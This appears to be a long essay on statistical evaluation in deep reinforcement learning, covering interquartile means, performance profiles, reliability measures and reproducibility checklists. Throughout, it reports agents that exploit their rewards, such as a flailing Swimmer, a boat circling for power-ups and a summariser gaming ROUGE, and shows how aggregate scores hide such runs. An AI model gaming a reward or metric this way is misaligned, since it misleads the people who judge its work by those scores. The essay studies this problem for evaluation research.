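Let $x_{m,n}$ be the normalised score of run $n$ on task $m$, for $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each. The reference points that count as 0 and 1 differ between suites. On Atari, they are a random player's score and a human's. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, they are returns of 0 and 1,000, the highest possible return. The choice affects how much an unusual run stands out. On Procgen, a suite of 16 computer-generated games, many papers divided scores by those of PPO, which let a few games dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

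A stratified bootstrap interval extends the bootstrap from one task to many. Each resample draws $N$ runs separately from each of the $M$ tasks and combines all $MN$ runs into one score. Pooling the tasks makes the interval reliable with fewer runs. In the case study, intervals for a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30 runs to be accurate, while intervals for combined scores needed five to ten.

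**Interquartile mean (IQM).** Sort all $MN$ scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(MN)}$, drop a quarter from each end and average the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{MN - 2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{MN-k} x_{(i)}, \qquad k = \lfloor MN/4 \rfloor$$

**Performance profile.** For every threshold $\tau$, plot the fraction of runs that score above it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

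$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

**Optimality gap.** This is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1. Runs above the target count as if they had just reached it:

$$\text{OG} = \gamma - \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min(x_{m,n}, \gamma)$$

**Probability of improvement.** Compare every run of algorithm $X$ with every run of algorithm $Y$ on the same task. If $X$ has $N$ runs and $Y$ has $K$, and $X$ wins $W_m$ of the comparisons on task $m$ and draws $D_m$, its probability of improvement on that task is

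$$p_m = \frac{W_m + \tfrac{1}{2}D_m}{NK}$$

The reported figure is the average over tasks. This is the same count of wins that the Mann–Whitney test uses.

### One high run in ten

Suppose an algorithm has ten runs on one task. Nine score exactly 1.0, and the tenth finds an exploit and scores 6.0. The last column shows what would change if the exploit were worth ten times as much:

| Measure | All ten at 1.0 | One at 6.0 | One at 60 |
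|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Median over runs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IQM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of improvement over ten baseline runs at 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Profile at $\tau = 2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Profile at $\tau = 10$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the mean and the profile depend on how high the exploit run scores. The IQM drops the top two runs, including the exploit run, and averages the six that remain, all at 1.0. The probability of improvement rises slightly because the exploit run beats all ten baseline runs, but it would rise just as much if that run had scored 1.01. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) reported that their new algorithm had only about a 60% probability of improving on its closest rival, and pointed out that this measure does not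 take the size of a gain into account.

The median in the table is the median over runs, but the benchmark median in the Atari papers is the median of task averages. With only one task, the benchmark median is that task's average, 1.5. An extreme task has little effect on the benchmark median, but an extreme run can change it by raising its task's average past the middle of the list of task averages.

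The bootstrap interval gives somewhat more information than the point estimate. For the mean of these ten runs, it extends from 1.0, for resamples without the exploit run, to 2.5, for resamples that contain it three times. The IQM's interval also widens, from 1.0 to about 1.8, because in some 7% of resamples the exploit run appears at least three times and one copy survives the trimming. A reader might notice that the IQM's interval extends only above its estimate. With five runs, which is more typical, a resample leaves out any given run with probability $(4/5)^5 \approx 33\%$, so the lower end of the mean's interval is the same as if the exploit had never happened.

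### One high run in a suite

A single run has even less effect when it is one of hundreds. In a performance profile over $M$ games with $N$ runs each, a run contributes either 0 or $1/(MN)$ at any threshold $\tau$, so however much its score changes, the curve moves by at most $1/(MN)$ at any point. With 26 games and ten runs each, that is 1/260, or about 0.4 percentage points. The shaded confidence band around the curve would usually be wider than that.

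A similar limit applies to the IQM, though not to the mean. If one run jumps from an ordinary score to an enormous one, it moves into the top quarter and pushes the lowest score there into the middle half. This raises the IQM by at most the gap between the lowest score in the top quarter and the lowest score in the middle half, divided by the number of scores in the middle half. If those two scores were 0.9 and 0.1 in a suite with 260 runs, one run could add at most 0.8/130, or about 0.006.

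An older kind of profile plots the fraction of tasks whose average score exceeds $\tau$. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which introduces a network design for Atari agents, still plots the fraction of games this way. One run can move such a curve by $1/M$, which is ten times as much as it can move the newer kind when each task has ten runs. In the example above, the task counts as a success at every threshold up to 1.5, although nine of its ten runs scored no higher than 1.0. The exploit run has more influence here, but readers can't tell from the plot that a single run was responsible.

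### A whole game in the trimmed quarter

The IQM sorts the runs of all tasks together and drops the best quarter overall, rather than the best quarter on each task. The dropped runs can come mostly from a few tasks with high normalised scores. With 26 games and ten runs each, the top quarter contains 65 scores, enough to include every run of six games. If all ten runs on one game used an exploit and scored 50, the IQM would be the same as if they had scored just enough to stay in the top quarter.

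Papers often report the IQM as their main result. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reported an IQM of 7.4 for a new agent on 60 Atari games, against 1.9 for Rainbow. With four runs per game, the IQM leaves out the top 60 of 240 scores, as many as 15 games produce. The paper also used each game's best single evaluation during training, a kind of maximum that Agarwal and colleagues had warned against. A lucky evaluation can therefore raise the scores in the middle half, but the very highest scores still affect the IQM only through their rank.

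Agarwal and colleagues give the game James Bond as an example of an extreme task. Two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 29 for the random player and 302.8 for the human, so a normalised score of 50 is about 13,700 points. In a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing all 55 games at human level. It adds almost nothing to the IQM, which drops the top 151 of DreamerV2's 605 scores (11 runs on each game).

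*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which learns a simulation of each game and practises inside it. According to the paper, the human reference player did badly on a few games, including James Bond, which makes very high normalised scores easy to reach. Hafner and colleagues also found that training the policy with a mix of two ways of estimating its gradient substantially improved the James Bond score. Neither explanation involves an exploit or describes what the agent did in the game.

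According to *OCAtari* (2023), a software library that labels the objects on Atari screens, the player steers a craft that can jump, dive and shoot, and must complete a series of missions. An agent could score 13,700 by completing missions skilfully, or perhaps by collecting points in one place without progressing. The score alone is no reason to assume that the agent was only collecting points. Watching several of the trained agents play would be a more direct way to tell.

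To deal with the distortion, Hafner and colleagues recommend normalising scores by the human world record instead of a professional gamer's score, then capping each one at 1 before averaging. Capping has the same effect as the optimality gap with a target of 1, since any score above the target counts as the target. In their experiments, removing a normalisation step from the agent's network cut the ordinary mean from 11.33 to 5.95 but left the capped mean at 0.25, so whether the step seems vital or irrelevant depends on which mean is reported.

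### The case for trimming

Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to want measures like these. With only three to ten runs, a researcher can't tell whether the algorithm would regularly reach an extreme score or just happened to reach it once. If the summary depends heavily on that score, as the mean does, the next paper to repeat the experiment will probably get a different answer. The median avoids this problem but discards most of the information. On 26 games, it depends on the averages of just two, and an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

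The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean, which trims no scores, and the median over runs, which trims almost all of them. In the case study, the IQM had much narrower intervals than the median and far less bias: for SPR, its expected value differed by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median. Statisticians have known since John Tukey's work in 1960 that trimmed means do well on heavy-tailed distributions, though they are less efficient than the mean when scores follow a bell curve.

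When Agarwal and colleagues used the new measures to re-examine published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, several claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely to be improvements on a given task.

Trimming is therefore sensible for ranking algorithms, and arguably more so if the extreme run is an exploit. But the summary is nearly the same whether or not such a run occurred, so anyone who wants to know has to check the individual scores. Agarwal and colleagues made that possible for their own study by releasing the score of every run, and they urged others to release theirs.

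The additional measures in their appendix mostly concern low-scoring runs. One is the average of the worst quarter of runs, which shows progress on the hardest tasks. Another is the fraction of runs that beat the human score. The appendix includes no matching average for the best quarter.

### What a profile preserves

Agarwal and colleagues warn that scores may be heavy-tailed or multimodal (having several peaks), in which case averages and their intervals give an incomplete picture. They show this with 100 runs of DER on each game. The scores on most games are not bell-shaped. Bank Heist and Frostbite have a long tail of unusual scores, and Hero has more than one peak.

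A profile keeps this information. Suppose six of ten runs on a game score 0.2 and the other four score 1.0. The mean is 0.52, though no run scored close to that. The profile drops from 1 to 0.4 at $\tau = 0.2$, stays flat, and drops to 0 at $\tau = 1.0$. The flat stretch shows that no run scored in between, and its height is the fraction of runs in the upper group. A single exploit run would appear as a long flat stretch on the right at a height of 0.1. When scores can't be negative, the area under the profile equals the mean, so the profile still contains everything the mean does.

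Most published profiles, however, pool all tasks, which makes much of the detail hard to find. In a suite of 26 games, the two drops in this example shrink to 2.3 and 1.5 percentage points, among the drops from 25 other games. The pooled curve also doesn't show which game or run produced each score. A flat stretch on the right could come from one run on each of several games or from every run on one game, which would need very different explanations.

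The plot's axis can also obscure a rare high score. If the axis stops at 8, a run that scores 50 looks the same as one that scores 9. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version with a stretched axis, which gives more room to score ranges that contain many runs. This makes typical runs easier to compare but compresses the sparse upper end, where a rare exploit run would be.

The obvious remedy is to make one profile per task. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood rejected this as too laborious because they would have had to inspect more than 100 plots for their 59 tasks.

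### Measures of reliability

Some researchers have measured the spread between runs directly. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) argued that two algorithms with similar typical scores can differ greatly in how dependable they are. They proposed measures of variation over time within one run, between runs, and between repeated episodes of one trained agent. They use two numbers for variation between runs.

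The first is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It shows how far apart ordinary runs are. It is 0 in the example with nine runs at 1.0 and one at 6.0.

The second is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. It is the average of the worst runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

Here $\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten runs, the CVaR is the average of the worst two. In the example, that average is 1.0, so the exploit run does not affect it. If the unusual run had scored −4.0 instead, as far below the others as it is now above them, the CVaR would fall to −1.5.

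Chan and colleagues define risk as the lower tail because they are concerned about costly or dangerous failures. That makes sense if a higher return always means better behaviour. An exploit breaks this assumption, since the run that most needs attention may have the highest score. The formula would work equally well for the upper tail, where it gives the average of the best tenth of runs, which is 6.0 in the example.

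The reliability measures revealed differences that don't appear in typical scores. Over 30 runs of each MuJoCo task, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adopts two of these measures, the interquartile range between runs and the CVaR, to study how the choice of reward function affects training.

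Tanaka and Mahmood keep more of the distribution. They object to the common practice of reporting a confidence interval for the IQM as though it described how much runs vary. Such an interval describes uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks towards zero as runs are added, while the spread of the runs themselves stays the same. Their alternative, min-max IPR-90, is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a percentage of the range of returns on the task:

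$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M_T - m_T} \times 100\%$$

$U^{(95)}$ and $U^{(5)}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs' performance, and $M_T$ and $m_T$ are the highest and lowest returns for task $T$. On 21 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the measure averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC.

They chose 90% as a compromise. They wanted the range to be wide enough to include bad outcomes that a user should worry about, but not so wide that a single run could distort it. They acknowledge that the exact figure has no theoretical basis. The rule works as intended with 100 runs, as in their experiments, but not with ten. The 95th percentile of ten scores lies between the ninth and tenth, and a program that interpolates between them would put it at 3.75 in the example, so the exploit run stretches the range considerably.

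The next table shows how many exploit runs it would take to change each measure, out of 100 runs on one task, if all the other runs had the same score:

| Measure | Exploit runs needed |
|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation or profile | 1 |
| IPR-90 | 6 |
| IQM or interquartile range | 26 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 96 |

An exploit that appears in one run out of 20 would therefore usually affect none of the last three.

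A single run can still change IPR-90 substantially in one way, by widening the range of returns it is divided by. In the DeepMind Control Suite, possible returns run from 0 to 1,000. The MuJoCo tasks have no known limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns observed in any of their experiments. Suppose the middle 90% of an algorithm's runs on HalfCheetah span 2,000 points and the observed returns range from 0 to 5,000, which gives an IPR-90 of 40%. If one run of any algorithm then reached 20,000 through an exploit, the figure would drop to 10%, and every algorithm on that task would look more consistent.

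The same paper also proposes a plot that shows the learning curve of every run, with the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile runs in bold and the rest faint. An exploit run would appear as a faint line far above the upper bold one, and the point where it separates from the others would show roughly when in training the agent found the exploit.

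## Why the studies recorded returns and not strategies

Even a plot of every run's learning curve shows only scores. In one of the first papers on reproducibility, Henderson and colleagues warned that this could mislead. They trained four algorithms on Swimmer, the three-link chain in a fluid, and found that an agent could settle into curling up and flailing, for a return of about 130. They linked to a video and advised researchers to show the learned policy in action as well as report its return.

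### What a return of 130 looks like

These are the paper's average returns on Swimmer, with five runs per algorithm. ACKTR is an on-policy relative of TRPO.

| Algorithm | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 31 | 21 to 46 |
| ACKTR | 50 | 42 to 55 |
| PPO | 107 | 101 to 118 |
| TRPO | 214 | 141 to 287 |

A flailing agent's return of 130 is higher than the average return of three of the four algorithms, and a learning curve that climbs to 130 and levels off looks like a success. The Swimmer reward is almost entirely forward speed, so a return of 130 over 1,000 steps means the agent moves at about 0.13 metres per second, roughly 60% of the average speed of TRPO's agents.

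Henderson and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 runs ended this way, or which algorithms produced them. Readers can't work this out from the averages, because different mixes of runs can have the same average. Two flailing runs at 130 and three swimming runs at 270 would average 214, and so could five swimming runs of uneven speed. The passage is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common it is.

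### What became of the advice

The advice to show the policy appears in the paper's section on how the choice of task affects results, but not in its closing recommendations. Those are to match the published performance of baselines, use many seeds, test for significance, and report all settings, implementation details and evaluation methods.

Readers also picked up the other findings. In the blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) lists three conclusions from Henderson and colleagues, on reward scaling, the number of seeds and differences between implementations. All three concern scores, although Irpan was clearly interested in behaviour and illustrated the post with videos of agents behaving strangely. Colas and colleagues took up the number of seeds and the significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals, performance profiles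 and better averages.

Conferences then turned some of this work into rules. Joelle Pineau, a co-author of the 2017 paper, helped to run a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme's checklist, which dates from late 2018 and became compulsory for submissions in 2019, when it had 17 items. For experiments, authors had to state whether they gave the number of evaluation runs, clear definitions of the measure and the error bars, and both an average and a measure of variation. No item concerned what a trained agent does.

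One likely reason is that the checklist covers all of machine learning and was based mainly on a checklist for the life sciences. A video of a policy would make no sense for most papers. The next version, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), came a little closer by adding trained models to the things authors might share with their code. Readers can download a trained agent and watch what it does, but they have to run it themselves.

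In 2021 the conference's programme chairs replaced this with a broader checklist that also covered ethics and social impact. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) write in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they took some of its wording directly from the earlier one. The only question on variation in the NeurIPS template is whether the authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2024 that question had become a long paragraph on how to calculate and label the bars, as Recht (2025) describes in *Standard error of what now*. The version online in April 2026 keeps the paragraph. Its 16 items range from software licences to the use of language models, and none is about showing an agent's behaviour.

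### The aim was to rank algorithms

None of these authors explains why they left strategies out, but the omission might follow from premises they state, most clearly from the question they set themselves. Colas and colleagues begin by assuming that a researcher wants to test for a difference in performance between two algorithms, and in 2019 they narrowed this to a difference between means or medians. To say which algorithm is better, a researcher needs a measure that ranks results from worse to better. Returns provide that ranking, but knowing that one agent runs and another slides does not.

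A small dispute over one statistical test shows how much this mattered. Henderson and colleagues had suggested three ways to compare two sets of returns: a t-test, the bootstrap and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The last one compares whole distributions. For each return $x$, it takes the fraction of runs that score at most $x$ under each algorithm, $\hat{F}_1(x)$ and $\hat{F}_2(x)$, and finds the largest gap:

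$$D = \max_x \left|\hat{F}_1(x) - \hat{F}_2(x)\right|$$

If the two sets of returns don't overlap, $D$ is 1. Henderson and colleagues compared ACKTR with DDPG on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, and found $D = 0.40$ with p = 0.70. The t-test gave p = 0.33, so the difference was not significant on either test.

Colas and colleagues rejected this test in 2018 because it can't rank algorithms, and they left it out of their 2019 comparison because it doesn't compare the centres of distributions.

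Suppose, for example, that algorithm A has ten runs with a return of 2,000 and ten with a return of 5,000. Algorithm B also has 20 runs, all with returns close to 3,500. The averages are equal, so a t-test finds no significant difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does find one ($D = 0.5$, p ≈ 0.012), but it doesn't show which algorithm to prefer, so it can't be used to rank them. The result would still give someone who wants to know whether the agents learned different things a reason to look at A's two groups.

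Researchers interested in strategies probably didn't lose much when this test fell out of favour. It uses only returns, so it can't distinguish runners from sliders that score the same. It is even less sensitive to a rare exploit than the t-test. If one run in ten finds an exploit and the other nine score the same as the baseline, $D$ is 0.1. With ten runs per algorithm, $D$ must reach 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, which would take seven exploit runs. The dispute matters more for the reason Colas and colleagues gave, which was that they had no use for a method that could detect a difference between algorithms but not rank them.

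Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem with performance profiles. If one algorithm's profile is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first algorithm stochastically dominates the second and clearly ranks higher. But they note that this rarely happens on a large suite of tasks because the profiles usually cross, sometimes more than once. So they went back to single numbers, such as the interquartile mean, for finer comparisons.

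If the wish to rank algorithms explains why studies left out strategies, researchers with other aims should report behaviour more often, and some do. Irpan describes a 2017 project by Popov and colleagues to teach a robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and one failure they reported was that the arm tipped the brick over without lifting it. They noticed this because they wanted a stacked brick. But Nagarajan and colleagues, who were studying sources of randomness and had no algorithms to rank, still measured everything in game points. The wish to rank algorithms therefore explains much of why strategies went unrecorded, but it can't be the only reason.

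### Benchmarks supply the reward

Another premise is that the reward is part of the task. Irpan calls Atari a nice benchmark because the goal of every game is to maximise the score, so researchers don't have to design a reward and know that everyone else uses the same one. In his view, the MuJoCo tasks are popular because the simulator tracks the exact position of every object, which makes a reward easier to write.

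*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* explicitly states that it reports the return in its first example experiment because the goal there is a high return per episode.

Researchers seem to report what the benchmark counts, even when the algorithm optimises something slightly different. Most algorithms train on discounted rewards, while most papers report the undiscounted total. DQN also clips each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so a 100-point target counts the same as a 1-point target, but papers still report the full game score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* defends a version of this practice. It argues that if a task has no discount and a researcher adds one to help training, the discount is part of the algorithm and shouldn't enter the measure of performance.

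Results reported on tasks with a separate measure of success support the idea that researchers use whatever measure the benchmark provides. Colas and colleagues mention the Fetch tasks, in which a simulated robot arm moves objects and performance is measured by the fraction of successful attempts. Researchers who work on these tasks report that fraction instead of the return. A more direct test would be to release a version of HalfCheetah that also outputs the share of each episode the body spends upside down. If papers began to include that figure, it would show that they had left it out mostly because the benchmark didn't output it.

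### Each run became one number

Colas and colleagues treat each run as one draw of a random variable, and Agarwal and colleagues write that each run provides "a scalar, normalized score". A plausible inference is that these explicit modelling choices also shaped what researchers saved, since researchers who treat a run as a number have little reason to keep anything else.

What earlier researchers saved limits what later ones can measure. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, they could compute their preferred bootstrap intervals only for algorithms for which researchers had supplied the score of each run. For three others they used a different kind of interval, presumably because they had only summary figures. Counting strategies in the same experiments would have required the trained agents or recordings of their behavior.

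The policies were small enough that storage was not an obstacle to saving them. Henderson and colleagues gave their TRPO and PPO policies two layers of 64 units. On HalfCheetah, where the agent observes 17 numbers and controls six motors, such a network has about 5,700 weights and takes up about 23 kilobytes.

Old experiment folders would be the best evidence of whether using the one-number model kept research groups from studying strategies. Groups that saved their trained networks could still have analysed them, while groups that kept only scores no longer had the data to do so. Either way, this explanation fits studies that reused other people's results better than studies that trained their own agents and could have watched them.

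### Watching and labelling take work

The simulator outputs a reward at every step, so computing a return takes only one addition per step. Researchers can also put returns from 55 games on a common scale. A label for a strategy, such as "curls up and flails", applies to one body in one task, and a person has to think of it before anyone can record it.

Irpan makes a related point about a HalfCheetah that learned to move along on its back. He writes that this looks foolish only because people can see the cheetah from outside and already know that running on its feet works better. The learning program receives a list of numbers and a reward, so an observer has to watch the agent and decide which differences matter. None of the reproducibility papers gives this as a reason for leaving strategies out, so this explanation is an inference.

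Some rough arithmetic shows how much work it would have been:

| Study | Trained agents | Time to watch each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah (Colas and colleagues, 2019) | 384 | 50 seconds (one episode at normal speed) | 5 hours |
| Five algorithms on 26 Atari games (Agarwal and colleagues) | 13,000 | 1 minute | 217 hours |

Watching the Atari agents would take one person about 27 working days, plus the time to devise labels for 26 games, which is a serious deterrent. Watching the 384 cheetah agents would take an afternoon, too little to be a deterrent compared with the effort of training them. Part of that work would also be easy to automate. The cheetah's observations include the angle of its body, so a few lines of code could flag every agent that spends most of its time upside down.

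Sometimes scores alone can reveal a difference in strategy. Irpan describes a 2017 experiment by Lanctot and colleagues in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other, in five runs with different seeds. Within a run, the two players learned to approach and shoot each other. When the researchers paired players from different runs, this behaviour did not carry over. The researchers could therefore tell that players from different runs had learned different habits without labelling any behaviour, but this method only works for tasks with more than one player.

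*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an imaginary laboratory in which researchers time rats in a maze and also record their wrong turns and how frustrated they seem. The paper calls performance only the first level of analysis, because the point of such an experiment is to find out how rats explore and learn. Rats are much harder to observe than saved programs, which anyone can replay as often as they like. If biologists find the effort worthwhile, labour alone can't explain why reinforcement learning researchers didn't record strategies.

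If labour was the main obstacle, studies of a single task should report strategies more often than studies of large suites. The 2019 study by Colas and colleagues used one task and hundreds of agents, and it reported only scores. This is one case against the explanation, but a count over many papers would be more convincing.

### Few runs meant few strategies to count

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the small number of runs to the computation required, since a five-run Atari experiment takes over 1,000 GPU days. They don't mention strategies, but having so few runs also makes it hard to measure how often a strategy occurs. Five runs will usually miss a strategy that appears in 5% of runs. If it appears once, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 0.5% to 72%. A researcher could reasonably decide that such a count wasn't worth publishing.

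However, the shortage of runs only explains why nobody published the frequencies of strategies. It should have made it easier to show every policy, because describing what five agents do takes less time than describing what 100 do.

The larger studies are also evidence against this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues had at least 100 runs per algorithm on each game, and Colas and colleagues had 192, enough for a strategy found in 5% of runs to appear about ten times. Both groups used the extra runs to study the distribution of scores more precisely. Mania, Guy and Recht used 100 seeds in 2018 and did describe some of their agents' gaits, so researchers could look at behaviour in a large experiment. A survey could check whether papers with 100 runs report behaviour more often than papers with five, as they should if computation was the main constraint.

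### Reviewers asked for error bars

Agarwal and colleagues point out that rigorous evaluation tends to make a paper's claims more modest, so researchers have little incentive to adopt it. They suggest that conferences and reviewers could require it, and cite the 2021 question on error bars as an example. They state that reviewers' demands affect what researchers measure, but it is an inference that strategies went unreported because no reviewer asked for them.

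The checklists can't have influenced the earliest papers, because Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 and Colas and colleagues in mid-2018, before the first checklist. Mostly, papers like theirs influenced the checklist, which was a response to the problems they had found.

The checklists also may not have applied much pressure. In 2019, 87% of submissions reportedly gave a clear definition of their measures, but 36% answered that error bars didn't apply to them, which Pineau and colleagues found surprising. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. About a third of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Under the 2021 rules, answering "no" is not a reason for rejection, and under the 2026 guidelines, heavy computation is an acceptable reason for leaving out error bars.

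In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers on new algorithms. The share of accepted papers with code rose to 74.4%, from less than half the year before. There was no comparison group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may explain only part of the increase. Still, the increase suggests that a line in the checklist about showing trained agents might have had some effect.

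One way to isolate the role of reviewers would be to compare papers on the same simulated robots at conferences that do and don't encourage video attachments, ideally by authors who have published at both. If their papers show behaviour only where reviewers expect a video, the reviewers are the cause.

Recht doubts that the error-bar rules help. He thinks the original question was reasonable, because reinforcement learning results can vary wildly, but says nobody has explained how the later guidelines improve papers. When a language model test has only 15 questions, he would rather people just looked at the answers, and the same argument applies to watching five trained swimmers.

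The explanations that best fit the evidence are that the studies aimed to rank algorithms and that the reward was already available to measure. Both apply to studies with five runs and to studies with 192, and both predate any checklist. The other factors probably made it easier to leave strategies out, though the labour of labelling may have been decisive in the Atari studies.

### The case for ranking by return

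There is a good argument that, for this purpose, the researchers were right. Suppose a fraction $p_b$ of an algorithm's runs end in strategy $b$, and that those runs have an average return of $\mu_b$. The algorithm's average return is then

$$\mu = \sum_b p_b\,\mu_b$$

Strategies already affect the result, since an algorithm whose runs learn a better strategy more often gets a higher $\mu$. If everyone agrees that the reward measures what they want, the algorithm with the higher $\mu$ is better on average, whatever strategies its runs learned. A researcher who ranks an algorithm lower because its cheetahs slide, despite their higher returns, has replaced the shared reward with a personal one. Another researcher may have different preferences, and then the two researchers' results are no longer comparable.

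Irpan mentions two-player games as an example of a clear reward, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody would rank a Go program lower because it won with strange moves. Some of the most interesting results in the field are strategies that people hadn't thought of, and a rule that rewarded familiar behaviour would score those strategies lower.

Returns averaged over every run, and measured in the same way for each algorithm, are also much harder to cherry-pick than videos. A video shows one agent, often in one episode, and the researchers choose which one to show. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only their best few runs, and a single flattering video has the same fault.

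Finally, in Irpan's experience, agents get stuck in poor local optima much more often than they find clever unintended solutions. When an agent is stuck, a low return is usually enough to tell that it has failed, whatever it is doing.

### When the ranking misleads

All of this assumes that $\mu_b$ is what strategy $b$ is really worth. Suppose the task's designer, after watching the agents, would value it at $v_b$. The ranking should then use

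$$V = \sum_b p_b\,v_b$$

For ordinary strategies, $v_b$ and $\mu_b$ may be close. For an exploit they can be far apart. In this invented example, the designer considers the exploit worthless:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on its feet (return 5,000, value 5,000) | 100% of runs | 80% of runs |
| Uses a simulator error (return 20,000, value 0) | None | 20% of runs |
| Average return, $\mu$ | 5,000 | 8,000 |
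| Average value, $V$ | 5,000 | 4,000 |

B scores 3,000 points higher on return but 1,000 lower on value. Running more seeds would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. An interquartile mean would exclude the exploit runs and produce a tie, which is better but still incorrect. Researchers can't calculate $V$ from $\mu$ alone, because $\mu$ doesn't show how often each strategy occurs or what it is worth.

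Irpan describes a real reversal of this kind. In 2017 researchers at Salesforce trained a program to summarise news articles and used reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The resulting model scored highest of those they tested, but its summaries broke up into sentence fragments. The researchers saw this when they read the output, and Salesforce chose a different model despite its lower score.

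He also cites a boat-racing game, described in an OpenAI blog post, in which an agent earns points for reaching checkpoints and collecting power-ups. The intended goal is to finish the race, but collecting power-ups over and over scores more points, so a boat that never finishes would rank higher on a leaderboard than one that does.

It is reasonable to call these rewards badly designed and to want to fix them, but someone has to notice the flaw first, and a high return doesn't reveal it. Henderson and colleagues also didn't treat benchmark rewards as the final goal, since they call the benchmark tasks proxies for real-world applications. Someone who wanted a robot to swim might take a return of 130 as evidence that an algorithm suited the job better than DDPG, ACKTR or PPO. They would have to watch the video to find out that the agent wasn't really swimming.

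## Where two groups of returns come from

When some runs of an algorithm learn one strategy and the rest learn another, their returns often cluster around two scores. This pattern can appear because some runs found an exploit, but also for more ordinary reasons, such as some runs failing to learn anything. The histogram of returns may look much the same in every case.

### A mixture of two groups

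Suppose each run has a probability $p$ of landing in an upper group, where returns average $m_2$, and otherwise lands in a lower group, where they average $m_1$. Returns within each group have the same standard deviation, $s$. The mean of all runs is

$$\mu = (1-p)\,m_1 + p\,m_2$$

The centre of the lower group lies $p(m_2-m_1)$ below this mean, and the centre of the upper group lies $(1-p)(m_2-m_1)$ above it. The expected squared distance of a run from the mean is therefore $s^2 + p^2(m_2-m_1)^2$ in the lower group and $s^2 + (1-p)^2(m_2-m_1)^2$ in the upper one. Weighting these by the size of each group gives the variance:

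$$\sigma^2 = s^2 + \left[(1-p)p^2 + p(1-p)^2\right](m_2-m_1)^2 = s^2 + p(1-p)(m_2-m_1)^2$$

The $s^2$ term is the variance among runs in the same group. The rest of the variance comes from the split between groups and is largest when the groups are equal in size.

Two groups of returns don't always produce two peaks. If the groups are equal in size and bell-shaped, each with standard deviation $s$, the combined curve has two peaks only when their means are more than $2s$ apart. A bell curve bends downwards within $s$ of its centre and upwards beyond that. The point halfway between the groups is $(m_2-m_1)/2$ from each centre. If that distance is more than $s$, both curves bend upwards there, so their sum has a dip. Otherwise, the groups merge into one peak. A smaller group has to be further away to form a separate peak. If it contains 10% of the runs, the means must be about $3.3s$ apart.

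In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times on Cartpole, a small task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs had returns around 20, no better than acting at random, and the other 30% had returns around 250. These figures give a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of at least 105. DQN usually learned nothing and sometimes did fairly well, but a reader who saw only the mean might think it usually learned a mediocre policy. The range within one standard deviation of the mean, −16 to 194, includes impossible negative returns and leaves out the successful group.

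Small samples make this worse. Three runs drawn from the Cartpole distribution would average about 20 if none succeeded (34% of cases), 97 if one did (44%), 173 if two did (19%) and 250 if all three did (3%).

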